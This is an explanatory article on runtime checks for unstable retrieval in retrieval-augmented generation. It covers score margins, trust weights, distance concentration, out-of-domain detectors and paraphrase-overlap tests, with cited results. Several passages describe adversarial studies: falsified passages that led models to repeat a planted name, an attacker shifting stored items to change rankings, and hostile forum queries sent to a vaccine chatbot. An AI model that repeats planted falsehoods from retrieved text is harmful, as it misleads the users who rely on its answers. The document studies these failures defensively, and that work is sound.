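# Runtime checks for unstable retrieval in retrieval-augmented generation: signals, responses and effects

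## What a runtime check on retrieval does, and what counts as unstable

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for text and adds what it finds to a language model's prompt to help the model answer a question. The collection may hold a company's files, a medical library or recent news, and its owner can update it without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters lack.

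The answer depends heavily on what the search returns, and searches go wrong. A runtime check, also called a guardrail, is a test that runs on each live query and can change or block what the system does next. A retrieval check estimates whether the fetched text is stable enough to rely on. If it is not, the system can search more widely, give the text less weight, mark the answer as speculative or refuse to answer. Researchers have no settled name for this kind of check and mostly study its parts separately.

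### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits each document into passages, the units the system indexes and fetches. Passages usually run to between 100 and 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Where the program cuts can cause errors. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline like those companies use and traced its errors to their stages. In one case, a cut separated the sentence about a travel firm's new online booking platform from the text that followed it. The search found the right document but retrieved only the text after the cut, and the system replied that the documents did not specify the platform. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured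 this kind of loss. With passages of 80 tokens, 23 of 500 questions lost their answers before any search ran, compared with 3 of 500 with passages of 140 tokens.

An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Training arranges these vectors so that texts with related meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the search scores every passage against it, most often by cosine similarity:

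cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The k passages with the highest scores form the top-k set. A high score only suggests that a passage is relevant, and it is an even weaker guide to whether the passage is true. Wang and Wu (2026) stress in *PAGR* that a small distance between embeddings does not prove a statement.

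Many systems add a reranking step, in which a second model compares the question with each candidate more carefully and reorders them. This step can drop a relevant passage that the search found. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The search found the passage with one defendant's eight-year term, but the reranker placed it too low to be passed on, and the system named the other defendant, who had received four years. The system puts the remaining passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction, often to use only the supplied text, and the language model writes its answer.

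A check can run at several points in this sequence. Before the search, it has only the question, which is enough to decide whether to search but not to judge evidence. After the model answers, it can compare the answer with the passages. It can also run between the search and the answer, when the passages and their scores are available but the model has not yet written anything. Corrective RAG (Yan et al., 2024) runs its check at this point. It grades the retrieved evidence, refines it if it looks plausible, and turns to a web search if it looks poor. Most stability tests belong here too, because the system can still change the set of passages.

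The simplest pipeline runs once, from search to answer. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, criticise this design because it has no loop for correcting a noisy first search, so a check must add one to do more than block. In agentic systems, the model chooses each search query and decides when to stop, so the same check could run after every search. Tang and colleagues note, though, that a rule for deciding whether to search again can also be wrong and end the search a round too early.

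### Four faults that can occur separately

The fetched passages may be irrelevant. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with three true but off-topic passages. The model abstained (declined to answer) in all 147 attempts, although it got 83.7% of the answers right with no passages, under a somewhat different instruction. A system can also answer when the passages are irrelevant. When Leung and colleagues asked their system where a company called Retail Emporium traded its shares, the top passages mentioned New York for unrelated reasons. The system answered "the New York Stock Exchange", although the collection did not contain the answer.

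A passage can also be relevant and accurate but lack enough information to answer the question. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a question about which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage says only that the drug treats hyperlipidemia, the broader family. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, passages like this reduced abstention by 13.8 percentage points compared with passages that named neither the disease nor its family, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. Partial answers seem to make models more likely to guess. Other researchers study the same problem as "sufficient context".

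False passages are a different problem. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, took a passage that supported the singer Tami Lynn as the answer to a question about a song and replaced her name with Anne Archer's. The edited passage still read fluently, stayed on topic and appeared to settle the question. Setiawan tested three small models with an instruction to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the evidence was missing, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When the set included a falsified passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. An instruction that works well when evidence is missing can therefore work badly when a passage is false. Passages can also be false without an attacker, for example when they describe a policy that has since been superseded.

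*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes nearly the same division, into incompleteness, irrelevance and inaccuracy, based on case studies of failed answers. Its example of inaccuracy is a text that credits Michael Tippett's opera *The Midsummer Marriage* to Benjamin Britten.

The remaining fault, instability, is a property of the set of retrieved passages, not of any single passage. Suppose a firm prints its office address in ten newsletters and someone asks for the address, with k set to 5. All ten passages score almost alike, so a trivial rewording may bring up a different five. This instability is harmless, because every passage is relevant, sufficient and true, and the answer stays the same. Retrieval can also be stable but wrong, which is worse, as when an embedding model ranks the same wrong passage first under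 every wording. A stability check is therefore useful only to the extent that instability tends to accompany the other three faults, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

### A working definition

As a working definition, a top-k set is structurally unstable if changes that should not matter would alter it, or if its passages form an irregular pattern.

The first half concerns sensitivity. A synonym in the question should not change which evidence the model sees, and neither should a dropped comma, a rounding error or a slightly different cut between passages. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives a simple condition for when it can. Take two competing passages whose scores differ by a gap Δ. Let a disturbance move the two scores by δs₁ and δs₂. Their order may flip once

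|δs₁ − δs₂| > Δ

so a small gap means that a small disturbance is enough. Lopez Fune writes this for the first and second passages. For the membership of the set, the pair that counts is the last passage admitted and the first one left out, and the gap between them is the boundary margin.

Lopez Fune's experiments used random synthetic vectors. As the number of dimensions grew, the gaps shrank and the sets before and after a small disturbance overlapped less. Real collections have topics, which random vectors lack, and this probably makes retrieval from them more stable, though not everywhere. The textbook *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) observes that when the data form clusters and the queries fall within them, finding the nearest cluster remains meaningful but finding the nearest point may not. A RAG search may therefore reliably find the passages about leave policy but choose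 among them almost arbitrarily, and the old and new versions of a policy are likely to be in the same cluster.

The second half of the definition concerns the structure of the retrieved set. The passages may split into groups that support different answers, or one may have little in common with the rest. The set may also contain a hub, a passage that appears among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries and so may have been retrieved more because of the geometry of the embedding space than because of its relevance to the question. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) classifies disagreements among retrieved passages, separating differences of opinion from outdated or mistaken information. Setiawan cites an estimate by Liu and colleagues that about a quarter of the contexts that systems retrieve from the web contain conflicting information. A set that contains a conflict can stay the same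 when the query is reworded, so a test for one half of the definition will not detect the other. The definition includes both because a program can check for them without knowing the right answer.

The literature also uses "unstable" in several other ways, so two papers that both report "stability" may have measured quantities with little in common. *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (2009) uses a definition by Beyer and colleagues, under which a query is unstable if all the points in the data lie at nearly the same distance from it, leaving little reason to return one over another. *JKO-RAG* (2026) compares the distribution over retrieved passages before and after small edits to the query, such as dropping a common word, adding a hedging phrase or removing capitals and punctuation. *Stable-RAG* (2026) examines the order of the passages, which can change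 the answer even if the set stays the same. Muthyam uses the term for the spread of answer scores over repeated runs with different random seeds, after a procedure that swaps each passage for a random one with a probability of 20%, so a system that scores equally badly in every run counts as stable.

### An invented example

An invented case puts numbers on the definition. An employee asks a company's assistant how many days of unused leave carry over into the next year. The six best passages have these cosine scores, and k is 5:

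| Rank | Cosine score | In the top-k set? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | yes |
| 2 | 0.82 | yes |
| 3 | 0.81 | yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | yes |
| 5 | 0.79 | yes |
| 6 | 0.788 | no |

Three of the five admitted passages come from the current policy and state the correct number of days. The other two come from an outdated policy that gives a different number.

The boundary margin is 0.79 − 0.788 = 0.002, a fifth of the gap between any other two neighbouring scores in the list. If the employee writes "holiday" instead of "leave", and the fifth score drops by slightly more than 0.002 relative to the sixth, the sixth passage replaces the fifth. The effect depends on which passages they are. If the fifth comes from the old policy and the sixth from the new one, the prompt goes from three new-policy passages and two old ones to four new and one old.

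The set is also unstable in the second sense, since its passages form two groups that contradict each other. A wide margin of 0.05 would have kept the same five passages, and the two groups would still contradict each other. The only other fault present is falsehood, since every passage is on topic and the up-to-date ones are sufficient.

### From signal to response

A runtime check measures a signal, a property of the query or the retrieved passages, and reduces it to a score. It then compares the score with a threshold to choose a response.

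*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a working example with two such checks. After the search, the system computes the cosine similarity between the query and each retrieved passage (the signal) and averages the results (the score). If the average falls below 0.3 (the threshold), the system rejects the query and shows the user a message (the response). After the answer is generated, a second check compares it with the passages in a similar way, using a threshold of 0.5.

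The leave question would easily pass the railway check, because its average cosine is 0.81. That check is meant to reject questions unrelated to railways. Average cosine is a sensible signal for that purpose, but it gives almost no information about whether the retrieved set would stay the same. A check on the boundary margin with a threshold of, say, 0.005 would have flagged the same question. Both checks have the same four links, but they give different verdicts because they use different signals.

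If the score passes, the system answers normally. If it fails, one option is to lower the weight of retrieval. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A Note on k-NN Gating in RAG*, give this response a precise form:

p(y | x) = (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x) + λ r(y | x)

Here x is the query, y is a possible answer, p_LM is the model's own prediction, r is the prediction from the retrieved neighbours, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the system relies on retrieval. The trust weight is the average of exp(−d²) over the k neighbours, where d is a neighbour's distance from the query. In the simplest version, λ is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 only if retrieval predicts better than the model by more than a penalty that grows as the trust weight falls.

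With vectors of unit length, d² equals 2 − 2cos, so the leave question gets a trust weight of about 0.684. Replacing the fifth passage with the sixth leaves the weight at 0.684 to three decimals. This weight, too, measures closeness rather than stability. Biau and Boyer present their model as a tractable stand-in for RAG, not a description of it. A system that pastes passages into a prompt has no λ parameter, so its designers would have to approximate one, for instance by leaving out doubtful passages or relaxing the instruction to use only the supplied text.

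The system can also widen retrieval by fetching more passages, rewriting the query or searching a different source, as Corrective RAG does with the web. For the leave question, raising k from 5 to 8 would admit the sixth passage, but it would also create a new cutoff after the eighth and might let in more of the old policy. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) describes how a larger k makes the retrieved set more likely to contain the right passage but also raises the share of irrelevant ones.

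The system can instead abstain, or give its answer with a speculative label, which is a visible mark that the evidence is weak or unstable. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats the choice as a routing decision for each query. The routes are an ordinary prompt, a guarded prompt with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passages lack the answer, and a fixed refusal that skips retrieval. For the leave question, refusing would withhold a number that is correct in three of the five passages, while answering normally might give the employee the old number.

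## Signals from similarity scores and distances

The signals that need the least extra computation reuse search scores. The system already scores passages to rank them, so it only has to compare those scores with each other or with a threshold.

### The top score and the first gap

The simplest signal is the highest similarity score. If it is low, the collection probably has nothing close to the question. The railway system's check on average similarity uses the same idea. A high top score is harder to interpret, because embedding models differ in the scores they give to unrelated texts.

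Lopez Fune's synthetic vectors show how large this effect can be. In one of the seven distributions tested, every coordinate is an independent draw from a Poisson distribution with mean 3. No coordinate is negative, so all the vectors point in broadly the same direction. In high dimensions, the cosine between two independent vectors is close to 3² / (3² + 3) = 0.75. Subtracting the mean from each coordinate reduces it to about 0. Embeddings from real language models can also share a dominant direction. A top score of 0.83, as in the leave question, may therefore mean a close match under one embedding model and a mediocre match under another. Designers need to know what unrelated passages score under the model they use.

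Gaps between scores avoid part of this problem, because a constant added to every score cancels out. Lopez Fune treats the gap between ranks 1 and 2, which is 0.01 in the leave question, as a measure of confidence in the ranking. This gap matters most when a system passes only one passage to the model. If it passes five, ranks 1 and 2 can swap and the model still receives the same evidence in a different order. A large first gap also doesn't rule out a change in the set, because the fifth and sixth passages can be nearly tied.

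### The boundary margin

The boundary margin measures the gap at the cutoff:

M = s₍ₖ₎ − s₍ₖ₊₁₎

Here s₍ₖ₎ is the score at rank k. To compute M, the system fetches k + 1 passages and discards the last. A pipeline with a reranker has two such margins, one where the search selects candidates for the reranker and one where the reranker selects passages for the prompt. A near tie at either point can change which passages end up in the prompt.

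The margin comes with a guarantee. Suppose a disturbance moves every score by at most ε. Take any admitted passage a and any excluded passage b. Before the disturbance, a leads b by at least M. The disturbance can lower a's score by at most ε and raise b's by at most ε, so the new scores satisfy

s′ₐ − s′_b ≥ (sₐ − ε) − (s_b + ε) ≥ M − 2ε

If M is greater than 2ε, the right-hand side is positive, so every admitted passage still outscores every excluded one. The top-k set therefore cannot change, although the order within it can. Biau and Boyer use the same argument in a proof about votes among nearest neighbours. The leading answer starts at least 3ε ahead, and errors of ε on each side reduce that lead by at most 2ε, so it stays ahead.

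In the leave question, M is 0.002, so the guarantee covers only score shifts below 0.001. That is enough for some numerical noise, such as rounding the stored passage vectors to 16-bit floating-point numbers, which moves a cosine score by at most about 0.0005.

The margin is far too small to guarantee the same retrieved set after a change of wording. With unit-length vectors, moving the query embedding by a distance r can change a cosine score by as much as r. Two wordings whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.98 look almost identical, but the embeddings are 0.2 apart. One score could fall by up to 0.2 while another rises by up to 0.2, so the margin would have to exceed 0.4 to guarantee the same set for both wordings. In the leave question, all six scores fit within 0.042.

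This bound describes the worst case, so the set may stay the same even when the margin fails it. If writing "holiday" instead of "leave" lowers every score by 0.05, the ranking does not change, even though the shift is fifty times the guaranteed limit. Scores of passages on the same subject tend to shift together. For two passages a distance D apart, the shifts differ by at most r × D, which is small when the passages are similar. But similar passages are also the most likely to have nearly equal scores, so you cannot tell from the margin alone whether rewording the question will change the set. Paraphrase tests check this directly by repeating the search with a reworded question.

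A tiny margin can also be harmless, as with the office address printed in ten newsletters.

### The retrieval-trust weight

Biau and Boyer's trust weight w(x) is the average of exp(−d²) over the k neighbours of a query x. It is close to 1 when the neighbours are close to the query and falls towards 0 as their distance from it grows. For the leave question, w(x) is about 0.68.

The weight is moderate even though the margin is small because the weight measures how far the question lies from its evidence, while the margin measures how clearly that evidence outscored the next passage. Adding 0.1 to all six scores in the example raises the weight to about 0.84 and leaves the margin at 0.002. Lowering only the sixth score, from 0.788 to 0.70, widens the margin to 0.09 but doesn't change the weight, because the weight formula never uses the sixth passage.

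Biau and Boyer use the weight to decide whether to use retrieval at all. Their rule compares two cross-entropies, which are penalties for giving a low probability to the true answer. Write ℓ_LM for the model's penalty on its own and ℓ_r for the penalty of a vote among the retrieved neighbours. The rule chooses retrieval when

ℓ_r(x) + ζ(1 − w(x)) < ℓ_LM(x)

and otherwise leaves the question to the model. The constant ζ sets how heavily distance counts against retrieval.

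Suppose the current policy's number is the only right answer to the leave question. Three of the five passages support it, so the vote gives it a probability of 0.6, and ℓ_r is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. With ζ at 1.16, a value taken from Biau and Boyer's test on images, the distance penalty is 1.16 × 0.316, or about 0.37. The rule then chooses retrieval if the model alone would give the right number a probability below about 42%. A general-purpose model is unlikely to have information about one company's leave rules, so the rule would normally choose retrieval, even with the old policy among the passages.

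Both cross-entropies depend on the true probabilities, which a live system does not have. It would have to estimate them, perhaps from earlier questions with known answers. The rule therefore describes the best possible decision within the model, but not how a live system should make it.

The image test used 1,797 pictures of handwritten digits. A simple classifier stood in for the language model, and Biau and Boyer replaced 30% of its training labels with random ones. The retriever classified each test image by a vote among the 31 nearest stored images. The gated combination classified 95.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.4% for the retriever and 93.3% for the classifier alone. When they added moderate noise to the test images, accuracy fell to about 44%, 39% and 32%, respectively. The average trust weight also fell from 0.83 on clean images to 0.26 at the heaviest noise.

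So the weight tracks how far a query has drifted from the stored examples, and the gate was useful in this test. But the test used images rather than text, and every stored image had a label that could be counted as a vote. Passages don't have such labels, which is one reason the model is only a proxy for a RAG system.

One of their theorems shows that as the collection grows with k small relative to it, the weight approaches exp(−D²), where D is now the distance from the query to the region that the stored examples occupy. For any query inside that region, D is 0, so the weight approaches 1 even when several candidates are almost equally close to the query. In a large collection, the weight therefore mainly indicates whether the query lies in that region.

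### Distance concentration

Small margins could simply result from distance concentration, the tendency of distances between points to become almost equal as the number of dimensions grows. If so, a margin check would flag nearly every retrieval.

Beyer and colleagues gave it a precise form in 1999. Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, restate the definition. Let DMIN and DMAX be the distances from a query to its nearest and farthest points, and let m be the number of dimensions. A nearest-neighbour problem is unstable if, for every η > 0,

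P[DMAX ≤ (1 + η) DMIN] → 1 as m → ∞

For any percentage, however small, the distance to the farthest point will almost surely be within that percentage of the distance to the nearest once there are enough dimensions. Beyer and colleagues also gave a test based on the relative variance, which is the variance of the distances divided by the square of their mean. If the relative variance shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions, m, grows, the problem is unstable. Durrant and Kabán proved in 2009 that if it does not shrink to zero, the problem is stable for a large enough collection.

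For random vectors it does shrink. The squared distance between two vectors is a sum of m terms, one per coordinate. If the terms are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average distance grows like √m while the spread of distances stays roughly constant. The ratio of spread to average is therefore about

σ / (2μ√m)

With independent Gaussian coordinates, distances in m dimensions typically differ from their average by about 0.71/√m times that average. This is about half the average in two dimensions and about 2.6% in 768, a common size for embeddings.

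Lopez Fune tested this with 500 vectors at a time, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. Once the coordinates were standardised, cosine similarity behaved nearly identically for all seven distributions beyond about 100 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, a small disturbance changed the top result more often, and a simplified RAG simulation retrieved the relevant item less often. These results look alarming because embedding models use far more than 100 dimensions.

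They would apply directly if embeddings had independent random coordinates. Lopez Fune acknowledges that real embeddings have semantic structure, which may weaken or strengthen the effect. Lakshman and colleagues instead start by observing that vector databases search real embeddings successfully every day, and ask which conditions make that possible. They prove stability for three kinds of search.

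The most developed result concerns systems like ColBERT, which store several vectors for each passage, one per token. To score a passage, the search finds the passage vector nearest to each query vector and adds up these distances to get the Chamfer distance. The search is provably stable if three conditions hold. First, the ratio of farthest to nearest distance among the individual vectors stays above some constant c by a fixed amount. Second, for at least one passage, the distance from the query to the passage's nearest vector is at least 1/c of the greatest distance in the collection, so that grouping the vectors into passages does not erase the contrast. Third, the sum of the covariances between the distances for different query vectors is not negative. The proof does not show that these conditions are necessary.

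Lakshman and colleagues checked these conditions on ColBERT embeddings of five standard datasets. The constant c ranged from 1.91 to 2.59, and the other two conditions held in every case. However, averaging all the distances can destroy stability. In an example they built, each passage contains vectors together with their exact opposites, so the averages cancel and every passage ends up at nearly the same distance from the query.

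A filter, such as "current policies only", can also produce stability. Suppose the search adds a penalty α to the distance of every passage that fails the filter. Let Δ be the largest distance between any query and passage, and let p be an upper limit, below 1, on the chance that a passage fails. The search is stable if

α > 2Δ / (1 − p)

For unit vectors, Δ is at most 2, so with p at 0.5 any penalty above 8 is enough. Systems that drop non-matching passages are in effect using an infinite penalty. For the leave question, such a filter would remove the old policy, but it would not separate current passages that are nearly tied, because they all pass.

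The third result covers sparse vectors, which have tens of thousands of coordinates, nearly all of them zero. The proof assumes that most of a vector's weight lies in a few coordinates and that queries and passages share heavy coordinates often enough. In synthetic tests, neither property produced stability without the other. The proof also needs technical conditions on how strong these properties are and how evenly the heavy coordinates are spread.

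None of the three theorems proves stability for the simplest kind of RAG search, which uses one dense vector per passage and no filter. The ColBERT result assumes stability between individual vectors. Lakshman and colleagues suggest that the sparse result may extend to some dense vectors, and they cite measurements showing that transformer embeddings vary along only about 20 to 60 effective dimensions. But in their own tests on random data, 32 dimensions were already enough to hurt approximate search, which saves time by examining only part of the collection. With a million random vectors, two popular methods missed more of the true ten nearest neighbours as dimensions increased. These losses did not appear when the vectors formed five clusters.

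These findings do not really contradict Lopez Fune's, because independent coordinates produce concentration and structure such as clusters can prevent it. For a runtime check, the more serious difficulty is that the definition compares the nearest point with the farthest. In the leave question, the nearest passage is at a distance of 0.58. If the collection also holds a canteen menu with a cosine of 0.1, the menu is at a distance of 1.34 and the ratio of the two distances is 2.3, well within the range measured for ColBERT. But the fifth and sixth passages differ in distance by only 0.5%, so a high ratio does not rule out a near tie at the cutoff.

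### How narrow margins usually are

Judging a boundary margin requires knowing what margins are normal between neighbouring ranks. A result from security research provides an estimate. In *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, Furon (2022) calculated how far an attacker must move a stored item to improve its rank for a given query. The item must move by a fraction 1 − t/x of its distance from the query, where x is that distance and t is the distance from the query to the item now holding the target rank.

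Furon found that in a very large collection this fraction depends on the two ranks and on one property of the neighbourhood, the local intrinsic dimension ℓ. It describes how quickly a neighbourhood fills up. Close to the query, doubling the search radius multiplies the number of items inside it by 2^ℓ. For ranks k_t and k_x, the fraction is distributed as

1 − B^(1/ℓ), with B drawn from a Beta(k_t, k_x − k_t) distribution

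Setting the ranks to k and k + 1 turns this into a formula for the boundary. The average relative gap between the last item admitted and the first one left out is

1 / (kℓ + 1)

Furon estimated ℓ on six datasets. It was often above 30 for two image collections with 2,048-dimensional vectors, and often below 5 for two collections of web-search vectors from Microsoft, which are closer to what a RAG system searches. The formula gives these average gaps:

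| k | Average gap, ℓ = 5 | Average gap, ℓ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to k. A threshold that works for five passages would therefore flag far more queries if the designers raised k to 20. This is one reason designers have to tune thresholds for each system.

The leave question has a gap of about 0.5%. With k = 5, about 11% of queries would have a narrower gap if ℓ = 5, and about half would if ℓ = 30. A near tie of this size is therefore fairly unusual in a collection with the lower ℓ but ordinary in one with the higher ℓ.

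Furon's model fits all six datasets closely, apart from some outliers. However, it assumes that the distances from a query to the stored items are independent, which is often untrue of company files. Reprinted newsletters and successive versions of a policy produce clusters of almost equal distances, so their margins are probably narrower than the formula predicts.

### Questions outside the collection

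Some questions have no good evidence to find. If someone asks the leave assistant about the weather, the search still returns five passages, and they may pass a margin check. Researchers call such questions out-of-domain, and a system can test for them before searching, using only the question's embedding.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested several such detectors across 16 domains, including COVID-19 vaccines and substance use. The method first applies principal component analysis to the collection's embeddings to find the directions along which the documents vary most. The researchers kept up to 200 of these directions, then chose a smaller number in one of two ways. The first keeps the directions with the most variation. The second runs a t-test on each direction, using example questions from inside and outside the domain, and keeps those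 that best separate the two groups.

The system then projects each new question onto the chosen directions and classifies it. The geometric detectors draw a ball or box around the question and take a majority vote among the example questions inside. If there are none inside, they reject the question. The other detectors are standard classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, trained on the same examples. All the detectors need both in-domain and out-of-domain example questions.

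The detectors did well when the outside questions, which made up half of the test questions, came from other domains. A support vector machine with directions chosen by t-test classified 97.6% of the test questions correctly for both COVID-19 and substance use, 96.3% for a set of StackExchange domains and 93.5% for MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions. A ball-shaped detector reached 98.5% on COVID-19 with only about 13 directions. But telling a vaccine question from a question about an unrelated topic is fairly easy.

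The harder test used 201 hand-labelled messages that users of the forum 4chan had sent to a real vaccine chatbot. The same support vector machine scored 60.7% on them. The best detector scored 77.1%, and even that may overstate how well it works. Three quite different methods all scored exactly 76.6%, which would happen if each rejected every message and 154 of the 201 were out-of-domain. Consistent with this, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report that most test questions in the attack settings fell outside the geometric detectors' boundaries.

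They also compared two detectors on 150 in-domain COVID-19 questions and 150 out-of-domain questions from 4chan. One was a Gaussian mixture model trained on attack questions written by a language model, and the other was GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job.

| | Gaussian mixture model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain questions accepted | 134 of 150 | 126 of 150 |
| Out-of-domain questions caught | 48 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
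| Time per question | about 26 microseconds | about 3.2 seconds |

The small detector let through more than two thirds of the questions it was meant to stop, and its overall accuracy was 61%, compared with 72% for the other method. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call the two comparable, which seems generous given these results. The small detector's main advantage is that it adds almost no time or cost to a query, so a system can run it every time.

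The number of misses may overstate the problem, because human raters scored the answers to missed questions higher for relevance (4.54 out of 5) than the answers to questions the detector caught (4.04). Many of the missed questions were probably close to the subject. Across the whole test, answers to out-of-domain questions were less relevant but not significantly different in medical correctness. A detector of this kind can keep an assistant on its subject, but these results give little reason to expect it to catch false answers.

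It would also have nothing to report about the leave question, which is exactly the kind of question the assistant is for.

### Stable and wrong

None of the signals in this section can detect retrieval that is stable but wrong.

Suppose the company's collection holds five passages from the old leave policy, each with a cosine score of at least 0.75, and a new embedding model scores the old policy's wording higher, adding 0.15 to each of those scores. All five old passages now score 0.90 or more, while the best current passage still scores at most 0.83. The old policy fills the whole top-k set, so the employee will get the wrong number. Every signal has nevertheless improved. The boundary margin has grown from 0.002 to at least 0.07, the trust weight has risen from 0.68 to more than 0.81, and the prompt no longer contains the conflict between the two policies.

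The margin proof is still correct in this case, because its ε measures how much the scores change between runs, and a constant bias cancels out in the difference. As an extreme example, an embedding model that gave every question the same vector would return the same five passages for any question, however it was worded. Hubs, which are passages retrieved for unusually many queries, are a milder form of the same problem.

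These signals also fail to detect false content in the collection. Biau and Boyer model such content by corrupting some of the labels attached to the stored examples. The trust weight does not change, because it depends only on distances, which the corruption leaves the same. A larger collection does not help, because as it grows, the vote among neighbours settles more firmly on whatever the corrupted labels support.

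Wang and Wu make this limit a design rule. In their framework, a system can use a similarity score or a model's prediction to propose a statement as a hypothesis, but it cannot certify the statement from a score alone, however high. Certification requires evidence from an admitted source or a valid derivation from statements that already have it. Even then, the guarantee depends on the source being right. For the leave question, the useful evidence would be the date each policy took effect, which the system would have to check separately from the similarity scores.

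## Signals from repeating the search

Similarity scores give only indirect evidence about whether a reworded question would retrieve the same passages. The direct test is to reword the question, search again and compare the two sets of passages. This test doesn't rely on any theory about distances or dimensions, but it requires at least one more search.

### How the test works

The system runs its normal search and keeps the top k passages. It then makes several variants of the query that should mean the same thing, runs the same search on each with the same k, and measures how much each new set overlaps with the original one. The score is the average or lowest overlap. The variants are used only for this comparison, so if the score is high enough, the model receives the user's question and the original passages.

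There are many ways to make a variant. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, used five:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Misspelling | "party" becomes "paryt" |
| Word order | two words in the question swap places |
| Synonym | "come out" becomes "arriving out" |
| Paraphrase | "why does king from tekken wear a mask" becomes "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask" |
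| Removal of common words | "where does the donkey talk in the bible" becomes "donkey talk bible" |

A system can also keep the query's wording and add a little random noise to its embedding. This needs no language model and no second embedding, but it is a weaker test than rewording the query. Suppose the embedding has 768 dimensions and the noise has length 0.2, about the distance between the embeddings of two near-identical wordings. For two passages 0.6 apart, the noise typically changes the difference between their scores by 0.2 × 0.6 / √768, or about 0.004. A rewording that moves the embedding just as far could change it by up to 0.12, because it can move the embedding exactly in the direction in which the two passages differ. Noise therefore mostly detects near ties at the cutoff, which the boundary margin already shows. If the fifth and sixth passages in the leave question are 0.6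 apart, noise of this size would swap them about one time in three.

The usual measure of overlap between two sets A and B is the number of shared passages divided by the number of distinct passages in both, also known as the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

When both sets hold k passages and share m of them, this equals m / (2k − m). Suppose the employee's question about unused leave becomes "How much holiday can I take into next year?", and the new search keeps three of the five passages. The two searches have returned seven distinct passages, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. The score falls quickly because each replacement lowers the numerator by one and raises the denominator by one. With k at 5, a single replacement lowers the score to 4/6, or about 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag any change in the set.

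The Jaccard index ignores order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes it into account by comparing the two lists at every depth and giving the most weight to the top:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) × (passages shared by the two top-d lists) / d

The sum runs over the depths d = 1, 2, 3, …, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight decreases with depth. For lists that stop at k, dividing by 1 − p^k puts the result back on a scale from 0 to 1. Take p = 0.8 and suppose again that three of five passages remain, each at its old rank. RBO is 0.91 if they are ranks 1 to 3 and 0.21 if they are ranks 3 to 5, while the Jaccard index is 0.43 in both cases. RBO is the better choice when a system passes on only its top one or two passages, or when the order of the passages affects the answer. For a model that reads all five and is little affected by their order, RBO can make a serious change near the cutoff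 look minor.

### How far real retrievers move

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, by Perçin, Su and colleagues, reports more than 1,092 experiments on this issue. The researchers combined four retrievers with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) consists of real Google searches, HotpotQA has questions that need more than one passage, and BioASQ has biomedical questions. GPT-4o rewrote each question to be more formal, to include redundant detail or to be vaguer, and a program added keyboard typos to 10% or 25% of the words. Each kind of change produced five variants per question.

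The table gives Recall@5, the percentage of known relevant passages that appear among the top five results. BGE is a dense retriever, which compares embeddings, and BM25 is a keyword method, which scores passages by the words they share with the query.

| Retriever and dataset | Original | Formal | Redundant | Vaguer | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, HotpotQA | 71.8 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
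| BGE, NQ | 64.6 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| BGE, BioASQ | 36.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BM25, BioASQ | 45.2 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Heavy typos did the most damage in almost every combination, and a formal tone did the least. The exception was BM25 on BioASQ, where redundant detail did more damage than typos, presumably because keyword search also matches passages to the redundant words.

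A drop in average recall gives a lower limit on how often the retrieved set changed, although recall doesn't measure overlap directly. A question's recall can fall by at most 100 points, and only if its set changes. With 25% typos, BGE's average recall on NQ fell by 30 points, so at least 30% of the misspelled questions must have retrieved a different set. The true share is probably much higher, because recall stays the same when one irrelevant passage replaces another, and gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

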